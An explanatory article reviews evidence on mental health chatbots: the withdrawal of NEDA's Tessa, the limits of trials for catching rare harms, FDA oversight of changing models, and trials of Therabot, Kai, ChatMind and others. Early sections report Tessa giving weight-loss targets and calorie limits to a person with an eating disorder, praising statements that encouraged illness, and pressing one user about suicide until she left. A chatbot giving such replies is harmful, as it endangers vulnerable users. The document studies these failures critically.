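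Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. In May 2023 NEDA was closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years and promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa mentioned "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Global News reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice from Tessa. On May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

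NEDA and Cass disagree about how this happened. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that the company had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" in 2022, which used generative AI to compose new replies, and that NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass never told NEDA about the feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. That explanation doesn't fit Maxwell's account, in which she began with an ordinary question.

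Thompson also said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such replies before (The Washington Times, 2023). But in October 2022 NEDA had passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, that Tessa had told her to eat "healthy" snacks instead of crisps. Rauws said that this reply was scripted, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws described another incident in early 2023 that did involve the generative feature, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

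The generative feature is the most likely source of the advice Maxwell received, but it does not explain the October complaint if Rauws is right that the reply was scripted. The public statements also do not make clear who approved the upgrade. Maxwell pointed out, and Gizmodo repeated, that outsiders could not tell how many of the 2,500 users had received harmful advice.

### What the trial result covered

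The trial tested a scripted chatbot on young women who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. By May 2023, Tessa could compose its own answers, and NEDA was promoting it to people who already had eating disorders. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) quotes NEDA's statement on the withdrawal, which refers to the "current version" of Tessa. The trial result did not necessarily apply to that version.

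The more a change to a chatbot affects what users read and how they might respond to it, the weaker an earlier trial becomes as evidence. Correcting a spelling mistake doesn't undermine the trial, but replacing prewritten answers with generated ones is a large change because the developers can no longer read every possible reply before a user does.

The result was also an average and covered only the outcomes the researchers measured. A harmful reply will not appear in the results unless it changes someone's questionnaire answers or somebody reads the conversation.

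### How rare harms escape a trial

Even a trial that recorded every serious harm could miss the rare ones. Suppose that 300 people use a chatbot and none has a serious event, such as a hospital admission caused by its advice. If each person has the same independent risk *p*, the chance of seeing no events among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

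*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 300 for 300 users, so the true rate could still be about 1 in 100.

If none of the 352 women given Tessa had such an event, the upper limit on the risk would be about 1 in 117. At that rate, about 21 of NEDA's 2,500 users would have had one, though the true number could be zero. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users without an event, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

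The calculation assumes that the researchers would have heard about every event. If a quarter of the 352 women had dropped out and nobody knew what happened to them, only 264 would count, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 88. Events that also happen without a chatbot are even harder to interpret. If 1% of women would have been hospitalized anyway and the chatbot doubled that to 2%, there would be an average of 3.5 admissions among 350 women without the chatbot and 7 among 350 women with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

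The count of users without an event must also restart when a company changes the software in a way that could affect the risk. A developer can partly make up for this by testing each new version with a standard set of questions before release. Maxwell's opening question would have been an obvious choice, and a tester who followed it up as she did might have found the problem. Such tests measure how often a chatbot gives bad replies, but not how often those replies hurt anyone.

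### What a process evaluation would have to track

To evaluate a chatbot like Tessa, process evaluators would need a dated record of every version, including changes to the company's wider platform, and of who approved each change. They could then match any reply to the software that produced it. If NEDA and Cass had shared such a record, they would have had much less to disagree about.

They would also need to read conversations, as Chan and colleagues did while developing Tessa. From December 2019 to May 2020, seven reviewers read up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, in no more than 60 hours total. They found that Tessa's stock praise could encourage illness. When one user said they had felt best about their body when underweight, Tessa replied that it was "awesome" to recognise a moment of confidence. Another user set the goal of not eating and got a virtual pat on the back. The team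 changed the second reply to a neutral thank-you, but admitted that it still did not address the plan to stop eating.

Fitzsimmons-Craft later told Michigan Public that the original Tessa "couldn't go off the rails". It could not invent diet tips, but these examples show that a fixed script was not safe by itself. Its advantage was that the team could replace a bad reply for all later users. In the review, the reviewers relied on their own judgement of what was inappropriate, did not check how far they agreed, and did not test whether the corrections helped users, which were all weaknesses.

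Evaluators need to check whether a chatbot refers the right people to human help and whether that help is available. Tessa looked for keywords that suggested a crisis and referred users to a hotline. Chan and colleagues report that this crisis module was triggered nine times. In one case, a user had written that negative talk about her body was only "hurting myself". Tessa repeatedly asked about suicide and whether she wanted to stop, until she gave up and never returned. Evaluators would also have to look for people in danger whose words did not match any keyword. As for availability, the developers had given people who screened positive for an eating disorder information about NEDA's helpline, which the charity was closing by the time of Maxwell's test. Thompson said afterwards that the decisions about Tessa and the helpline were separate.

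From 10 March 2020, after many corrections, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. A process evaluation that ended there would have been favourable, but it would not have covered the most important change, the generative feature that Cass added about two years later. Chan and colleagues had advised developers to keep reviewing conversations even after a program was "finalized", because any change could introduce new faults. They had seen this happen in January 2020, when a new reminder left some users unable to stop Tessa's messages.

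Developers of a later chatbot, JEM, did continue evaluating it after launch. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users during the chatbot's first six months of public use. Surveys can reveal common complaints, but they are likely to miss someone who followed a bad reply and never came back.

### The wider evidence on harm

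*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) is the most detailed review of research on such harms. LLM stands for large language model. The review includes 119 of the 3,137 articles screened.

| Subject | Articles | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary, with no new data |
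| Use for mental health support | 29 | Mostly tests with invented messages |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and a few experiments |
| Emotional or social dependence | 36 | Mostly correlations measured at one point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual articles and one test with invented messages |

The tests show that chatbots can respond badly to people in crisis, but not how often this happens to real users or how it affects them. Diel and colleagues conclude that researchers have not studied whether bad replies worsen mental health. Only two studies of mental health support examined conversations between patients and chatbots. One of them found a risk of harmful replies about eating disorders, so Tessa's failure was not unique.

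There is more evidence on dependence, but it is hard to interpret. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, but the researchers measured it with a questionnaire they had devised themselves. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. This gives some reason to doubt that chatbots cause the poor mental health often seen in dependent users, though one observational study cannot rule it out.

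The review left out research on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers did not rate the quality of the studies, and they agreed only moderately on which ones to include. They say they found no randomized trials of harm, but they describe one with 981 participants. Chung and colleagues (2026), who reviewed harms reported in the media, say that formal safety monitoring is needed to learn whether those reports reflect real clinical risks.

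### What regulators ask for when a model changes

Diel and colleagues cite advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, as saying that mental health apps built on large language models should be safe. The FDA has discussed what this could involve when a model changes. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to consider generative AI devices for mental health. By then, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

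The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a nonbinding discussion paper, describes a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make, including some that would otherwise require a further application. For adaptive software, the FDA would look at how precisely the plan describes the changes, what limits it puts on automatic updates and how the manufacturer will track performance. It would also look at how users will learn about automatic changes and whether anyone must be notified if the device stops working as intended.

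A plan like this might have exposed the disagreement between NEDA and Cass before any user saw a generated reply. But it would apply only if the FDA regulated the chatbot as a medical device. The legal definition of a device covers products intended to prevent disease, but not software that merely encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices. Most mental health apps on sale are wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed.

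The committee wanted better evidence before launch than Tessa had. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members asked for comparisons stronger than a waitlist and for false-negative rates for safety events, meaning how often a system misses a sign of danger. Because developers keep updating their models, members also wanted strong monitoring after launch that covers declining performance, overuse and reports of harm. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that evidence collected after launch should mirror that collected before it.

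Speakers disagreed about whether this is feasible. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research organisation, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Nicholas Jacobson, a co-author of the Tessa transcript study, said developers should do the continuous testing and the FDA should audit how they do it. He had since developed Therabot, and his team monitored every message in near real time during its trial. Two speakers from MIT proposed giving independent researchers access to test the systems with simulated patients.

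When a committee member asked how often a changing system should be revalidated, the recorded answer was about who should monitor it. Patricia Areán, a clinical trials specialist, said that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges in a chatbot should have its own trial. Auditing the developer's testing is more practical for frequent small updates, but it depends on the developer disclosing them. Independent testing would be a useful safeguard here, since outsiders found Tessa's dieting advice just by asking it questions.

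## Therabot and trials against stronger comparison groups

The FDA's advisers wanted chatbots compared with something stronger than a waitlist. The 2025 trial of Therabot, which produced the best-known positive result for a generative chatbot, used a waitlist. In 2026 other teams published trials that compared chatbots with ChatGPT, group therapy and children's books. The chatbots' advantage was usually small or absent, although one chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy did.

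### Woebot and an e-book

An early trial had already used a comparison group other than a waitlist. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, tested Woebot, a chatbot that taught CBT in short daily conversations. They knew of no earlier randomized trial of a text-only therapy chatbot. Woebot asked users how they felt and what was going on, then offered a short video or a word game about an idea from CBT. It could interpret some of what people typed, but its replies followed a fixed decision tree.

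The team recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. They randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and sent the other 36 a link to a US National Institute of Mental Health e-book about depression in college students. Two weeks later, after adjustment for starting scores, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. The groups did not differ in anxiety or on two measures of mood.

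An e-book should be harder to beat than a waitlist because it gives the comparison group something to do, but many of the students may hardly have opened it. Students with Woebot checked in about 12 times in two weeks, while only 13 people in the e-book group left comments detailed enough to suggest that they had read the book even once. In the e-book group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The analysts estimated the missing scores statistically, assuming that students who dropped out would have scored like similar students who stayed.

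The book also described depression without teaching CBT, so Woebot's advantage could have come from the CBT or from the conversation, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged. They recommended an interactive CBT course as the next comparison. Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot, employed part of the research team.

The students' comments suggest that the conversation with Woebot helped. When asked about the best thing in their experience, nine mentioned the daily check-ins, which made them feel accountable, and seven mentioned Woebot's empathy or personality. Only two mentioned insights into their own thinking, which CBT is meant to provide. Ten complained that Woebot misunderstood them or got confused. Comments like these are a good source of hypotheses about mechanisms, but the features people enjoy may not be the ones that help them.

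### The Therabot trial

Therabot generates its own replies. Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth began developing it in 2019 and trained it on therapy dialogues prepared by experts and based largely on CBT. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems.

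The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app sent the Therabot group daily prompts to start a conversation. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial, gives the main results. A positive effect size means the Therabot group did better than the waitlist group.

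| Therabot compared with the waitlist | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression: average fall on the PHQ-9 | 6.1 points against 2.6 | 7.9 points against 4.2 |
| Generalized anxiety | d = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concern about weight | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

These are large effects by the usual convention, and they mostly lasted after the prompts stopped. Only seven people withdrew or were lost to follow-up over the eight weeks, so missing scores are a much smaller problem than in the Woebot trial or REEACT.

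Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports even larger figures, with average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. These are changes within the Therabot group, before subtracting any improvement in the waiting group. The 51% is a fall of 7.9 points from a starting depression score of about 15.5. If the waiting group started at about the same level, as random assignment makes likely, its fall of 4.2 points was about 27%. Slightly less than half of the reported improvement in depression would then be due to getting Therabot.

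People used Therabot far more than REEACT's patients used their programs. About 95% of the group tried it, and they averaged 260 messages, 24 days of use and 6.18 hours. The number of messages per person ranged from 1 to 1,557. Participants rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot at an average of 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues describe as similar to ratings in ordinary outpatient therapy.

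Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. About 100 people sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages, but if each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff had to correct. The trial therefore tested Therabot under the supervision of trained staff, and an unsupervised version might do worse. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

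The National Elf Service also points out that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were already receiving other treatment. The other treatment is a less serious problem, because random assignment should have spread those people fairly evenly between the groups. It would matter if, for example, people on the waitlist put off starting other treatment because they expected to get Therabot soon.

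Jacobson called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no group with a therapist, so this comparison relies on other trials. It is partly fair, because Therabot's effects are not far below the average that Cuijpers and colleagues found for human therapy against a waitlist, but using a waitlist as the comparison probably inflates both effects. Heinz and colleagues say that future trials need an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

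### What a waitlist comparison mixes together

The gap between Therabot and the waitlist has at least four possible sources:

*difference = content + attention + expectation + effect of being told to wait*

Content is what the developers put into the chatbot, such as CBT techniques. Attention is the time people spent describing their troubles to something that replied, plus any contact with the trial's staff. Expectation is the improvement that comes from people believing they are getting a treatment that works, including a tendency to answer questionnaires more positively. It could be strong among people who answered an advertisement for an AI therapy trial. Being told to wait can also make the comparison group improve less than it otherwise would, which widens the gap between the groups.

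At four weeks the gap between the groups on the PHQ-9 was 3.5 points. The trial would have given the same result whether content contributed 3 of those points or only half a point, with everything else making up the rest. The contributions may also not be additive, because someone who expects an exercise to work may practise it harder.

People on waitlists also fare very differently from one trial to the next. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-guided therapies for social anxiety, shows how much this can matter. People who used the psychodynamic therapy (which looks for the roots of a problem in feelings and relationships) improved by 0.79 standard deviations, and those who used the CBT version improved by 0.72. A developer could have advertised either figure, but people on the waitlist improved by 0.54, and with a small sample, there was no significant difference at the end of treatment.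 A month later, the psychodynamic version was significantly ahead of the waitlist (d = 0.65), while the CBT version's lead of 0.51 was not significant.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested the chatbot Wysa on people on a real waiting list for the NHS's talking-therapy service in London. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. This is only weak evidence that Wysa is useless, because the team randomized just 76 people and lost touch with 30. But without a comparison group, ordinary change during the wait could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of the app.

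Waitlist trials still have a practical use. Jacobson says that the United States has one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. For most of those patients, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, so comparing the two is informative, as long as being told to wait does not itself make people worse. A health service choosing between a specialised chatbot and a cheaper general one needs to know whether the benefit comes from CBT or from attention, but a service with no therapists to offer does not.

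Stronger comparisons also cost more. For a trial with two equal groups and the usual statistical standards, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n ≈ 16 ÷ d²*

A trial needs about 25 people in each group to detect an effect size of 0.8, like those in the Therabot trial. It needs about 400 in each group to detect an effect size of 0.2, a plausible difference between two reasonable treatments. A team that replaces the waitlist with an active control without recruiting many more people will probably find no significant difference, even if the treatments do differ.

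### ChatMind against ChatGPT

The most direct way to test a chatbot's specialised content is to compare the chatbot with a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They tested ChatMind, a generative app based on solution-focused brief therapy, in which the client names a goal and looks for a small step towards it. The analysis covered 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, with 44 assigned to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no treatment.

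The ChatMind group was supposed to complete nine structured sessions in three weeks. The ChatGPT group was supposed to have nine conversations of at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, treating ChatGPT as an AI therapist. Both groups therefore got conversation, attention and some reason to expect help, and ChatMind mainly added therapeutic structure.

Compared with no treatment, ChatMind lowered PHQ-9 scores by 2.7 points (d = −0.47) and ChatGPT by 2.5 points (d = −0.44). The two chatbots differed by 0.2 points. Neither significantly affected anxiety, wellbeing, or scores on a second depression questionnaire that covers how much symptoms interfere with daily life. Kuta and colleagues note that even the PHQ-9 improvements are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers often treat as the smallest worthwhile change.

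The trial was too small to show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy chatbot. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots ran from −0.46 to 0.39 standard deviations, so either could be moderately better. The team had planned the trial to detect a very large effect of 1.24, which would need only 16 people in each group.

The benefit over no treatment is also uncertain. For ChatMind, the team used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and corrected for running eight tests. The result was barely significant, at P = .046. A two-sided test with the same correction would have given about .09. The ChatGPT comparison was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests. The paper also gives conflicting dropout figures. By one count, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but by another, only 71 stayed in the study.

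Only 39% of the group using ChatMind, the specialised app, did all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the app recorded sessions that people started, while ChatGPT users confirmed their own. ChatMind users also needed a promotional code to get in, and some may have found the app's format rigid. Among people who followed the instructions, ChatGPT users improved slightly more, but the people who chose to finish were not a random sample of each group.

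The simplest explanation for these results is that most of the short-term benefit came from things the two chatbots share. The underlying model might give competent advice without special instructions, or people might benefit from putting their worries into words and expecting to feel better. A fourth group who wrote about their problems in a diary would help separate these possibilities.

Woebot's developers used an even tighter comparison to isolate the effect of generative features. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial in which 81 people used a version of Woebot with these features and 79 used the same product with scripted replies. Neither group was told which version it had, so their expectations should have been similar too. But participants used Woebot for only two weeks, with no follow-up, so the trial is better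 suited to assessing safety and user experience than lasting benefit.

### Kai against group therapy

A much larger trial compared Kai, a commercial chatbot, with treatment from human therapists. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waitlist.

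Kai users ended up 2.2 points lower on the GAD-7 than people in either of the other groups, and 2.0 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waitlist. On the 100-point WHO-5, they gained 5.7 points more than the therapy group and 9.2 more than the waitlist. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ. At first glance, this is the best result for any chatbot in the trials described here, because the sample was large and one of the comparison groups received a real treatment.

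*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same trial in more detail, though it reports 977 students. Its figures show where the gap in anxiety came from.

| Average GAD-7 score | Start | 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | −0.9 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | +1.2 |
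| Waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 | +1.2 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other two groups getting worse. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Anat Shoshani as saying the study took place during "a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability". The advantage can still be real, since all three groups lived through this period and protecting people from rising anxiety is a benefit. But the finding may not carry over to calmer times, and it is odd that therapy did no better than waiting.

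Perhaps this group therapy was a poor treatment for anxiety. A psychologist led weekly 90-minute sessions for about 20 people at a time, which leaves less than five minutes per person. The therapy did help with depression, and Kai outperformed it there by only 0.65 points, a difference that did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance. The waitlist result is also odd. Only 7% of the waitlisted students who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more had fallen below 10 after 12 weeks, and regression to the mean alone would normally produce a higher figure.

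Group therapy is a demanding comparison, but it is less useful for finding out why Kai worked. Kai was available at any hour, adapted to each user and let them write in private. The groups met at a fixed time, followed a shared agenda and required people to talk in front of others. Shoshani and colleagues accept that any of these differences could explain the result. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in fewer ways, so a clear difference between their outcomes would have been easier to interpret.

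The trial itself also gives reasons for caution. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. The team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. The Kai group still had better anxiety and wellbeing scores than the other groups three months after treatment, but only 64% of the students answered the questionnaires at that point.

In the second paper, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points, compared with the waitlist, among students who were very lonely at the start, and by 1.1 points among the least lonely. Lonely students also used it about twice as much, writing roughly 2,500 words a week compared with 1,200. In an exploratory mediation analysis, heavier use accounted for the link between poor relationships and improvement. This fits the hope that Kai reaches people who have nobody else to talk to. However, the students decided how much to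 write, so the analysis cannot show that writing more caused the improvement.

The trial is less informative about dependence. The team used the loneliness questionnaire to sort students by their loneliness at the start and did not report it as an outcome, so the published results do not show whether lonely students were less lonely after 12 weeks with Kai. Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may have felt well enough not to need it, or begun to treat Kai as a substitute. Substituting Kai for therapy would harm someone whose problems Kai cannot treat, such as post-traumatic stress, and none of the symptom scores picked up that kind of harm.

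### A chatbot against children's books

The longest of these trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot about maternal health, and the other half got a children's book every month. The design matches a registered trial of a chatbot called Rosie. According to that trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, mothers in the comparison group were expected to read the books with their babies.

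After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). The PHQ-9 interval excludes an average improvement in depression of much more than one point, well below the 2 to 3.5 points in the waitlist and no-treatment comparisons above. The groups also did not differ in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, effective contraception or sleep.

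Children's books are a reasonable control because mothers receive them regularly, can see that somebody is taking an interest, and get something pleasant to do with their babies. The books could improve a mother's mood a little, which would hide a small benefit of the chatbot. But they have no obvious connection with anxiety, so mothers who got them had less reason than chatbot users to expect their symptoms to improve. If expectation alone had a strong effect, the chatbot group should have improved more than the book group, but it did not.

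The result is weaker evidence about therapy chatbots than Yesil's headline suggests. Rosie was built to answer questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, and mothers did not have to be distressed to enroll, so many may have had few symptoms to reduce. A year is also a long time to keep using an app, and the main analysis compares mothers by whether they were offered access to Rosie, not by whether they used it. The trial is best read as evidence that making a helpful source of information available is not enough to improve mental health.

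Within the chatbot group, heavier users slept longer but were more anxious. Yesil rightly leaves open whether anxious mothers asked more questions or the chatbot's answers made them more anxious. In the Kai trial, heavier use was associated with lower anxiety, which is one more reason to doubt that the amount of use indicates benefit or harm.

### The bond with the chatbot as a mechanism

Developers often suggest that chatbots help because users form a therapeutic alliance with them. In the Kai trial, users who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more (β = 0.31) and improved more (β = −0.58). These coefficients are in standard deviations, so a user whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have symptoms about 0.58 standard deviations lower, which is a strong association.

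The link between alliance and improvement may not be causal, since recovery can strengthen the bond, and a hopeful person may bond easily and recover quickly. People on a waitlist have no chatbot, so they cannot rate their alliance with one. Researchers therefore have to compare users with one another, and that comparison is not randomized. A trial with another chatbot as an active control could provide better evidence by measuring alliance in both groups and checking whether the chatbot that produced the stronger bond also produced the greater improvement.

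Users can also give a chatbot high alliance ratings within days of installing it. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 people who had installed Wysa within the past five days. Their average rating was 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5, about the same as Therabot's 3.59. Since users give such ratings this early, the ratings probably reflect a good first impression at least as much as trust built over a course of therapy. A good alliance score also does not guarantee benefit, since Wysa did no better than an ordinary wait in the small NHS trial.

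The questionnaire was also written for therapy between people. It covers agreement on goals and tasks as well as the emotional bond. A chatbot that sets clear exercises and never disagrees might score well on all three without addressing a patient's avoidance, as a good therapist would.

Evidence that participants bonded with Therabot is also ambiguous. Jacobson said that they "would almost treat the software like a friend" and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. This could mean that Therabot helped when no therapist would have been awake, or that participants were beginning to depend on it emotionally. The trial's secondary outcomes of alliance, engagement and satisfaction would look good in either case.

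### Pooling the trials

Most of these trials used the PHQ-9, so their results can be set side by side without converting them to effect sizes.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Time of measurement | Advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 points |
| Woebot | E-book | 2 weeks | 2.5 points |
| Kai | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 1.9 points |
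| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7 points |
| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | 12 months | 0.2 points |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 points |

The advantage is smallest against the three strongest comparisons. The trials differ in many other ways, such as how depressed people were at the start, so the fairest evidence comes from the ChatMind and Kai trials, which each included two comparison groups. In both trials, the advantage in depression was less than half as large against the active treatment as against the other group. Kai's effect on anxiety did not follow this pattern. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* found that the therapy app Limbic Care did not beat an active control, despite heavier use.

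A meta-analysis combines such results into one estimate. Reviewers convert each trial's result to an effect size *gᵢ*, then take a weighted average:

*pooled effect = Σ wᵢgᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (sᵢ² + τ²)*

Here *sᵢ* is the trial's standard error, which is smaller in larger trials, so larger trials get more weight. *τ²* is the variance of the true effects, which reviewers call heterogeneity. It measures how much the results would still differ if every trial were enormous. When *τ²* is large, the weights become more equal and the average describes any single trial less well. For example, Therabot's 3.5 points and the maternal health chatbot's 0.2 average about 1.9, which is far from both results.

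A November 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* pooled 20 trials of chatbots and found an average effect on depression of *g* = −0.21, where a negative figure favours the chatbot. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 6, that is a difference of about 1.3 points. Under a stricter method of calculation, the confidence interval included zero.

The choice of method matters because reviewers have to estimate *τ²* from the trials, and 20 trials do not give a precise estimate. The simplest method treats the estimate as exact. Stricter methods, such as Hartung-Knapp, allow for its uncertainty and usually give a wider interval. Suppose 20 trials have an average effect of −0.21 with a standard error of 0.10. The simple interval is −0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or −0.41 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. If the stricter method gives a standard error of 0.12 and uses a multiplier of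 2.09, the interval around the same average is −0.46 to 0.04. This includes zero, so a reviewer could no longer rule out chance as the explanation.

A confidence interval of this kind is about the average across trials. Someone who is about to introduce a chatbot in a new place needs the prediction interval:

*pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)*

If the true effects in the invented trials have a standard deviation (*τ*) of 0.30, the prediction interval is −0.21 ± 2.10 × √(0.09 + 0.01), or −0.87 to 0.45. The next chatbot could work as well as good therapy does against a waitlist, or it could make people moderately worse. More trials of the same mixed kind would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval, because the chatbots, users and comparison groups would still differ.

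Reviewers can reduce this problem by pooling similar trials separately. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, set out to do this for university students because earlier reviews had often combined different ages, outcomes, types of chatbot and comparison groups. Combining types of chatbot is a particular problem. Kuta and colleagues point out that most trials in a 2023 review that found a benefit for depression tested chatbots that retrieve prewritten replies, and that a 2025 review of young people included only three studies of generative chatbots. Averages from those reviews are mainly evidence about programs like Woebot and may be a poor guide to the effects of Therabot or ChatGPT.

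## Limbic Care: more engagement without better symptoms

Many people who try a therapy app soon give up on it, so developers work hard to keep them using it. REEACT attributed its disappointing result to low use, which implies that patients would have improved more if they had used the programs more. A trial of Limbic Care, a CBT app built on generative AI, gives reason to doubt this. People spent almost four times as long on the app as others spent on a workbook containing the same course, but their anxiety and depression did not improve more.

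### One course in two formats

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports the trial, which Jessica McFadyen and her colleagues ran for six weeks in June and July 2024. They recruited 540 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned 322 to Limbic Care and 218 to a digital workbook. All the participants had raised scores for anxiety or depression, and none was in therapy.

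Both formats offered a choice of courses on worry, low mood or sleep, with the same lessons and exercises. The workbook presented them as text, pictures and boxes to fill in. The app led people through the exercises in conversation and adapted them to each person's problems. It also had an open-ended chat for emotional support and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot asked about a problem and suggested an exercise for it. The researchers encouraged both groups to use their materials four times a week, but paid them only for answering weekly surveys.

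| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in the last week | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |

App users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it. The gap may be smaller, because 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook at some point and the team could not track use on paper. The time recorded for the app also includes the open-ended chat, so app users did not necessarily do 3.8 times as much CBT. The team had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to minutes because it could not tell which workbook pages participants had read.

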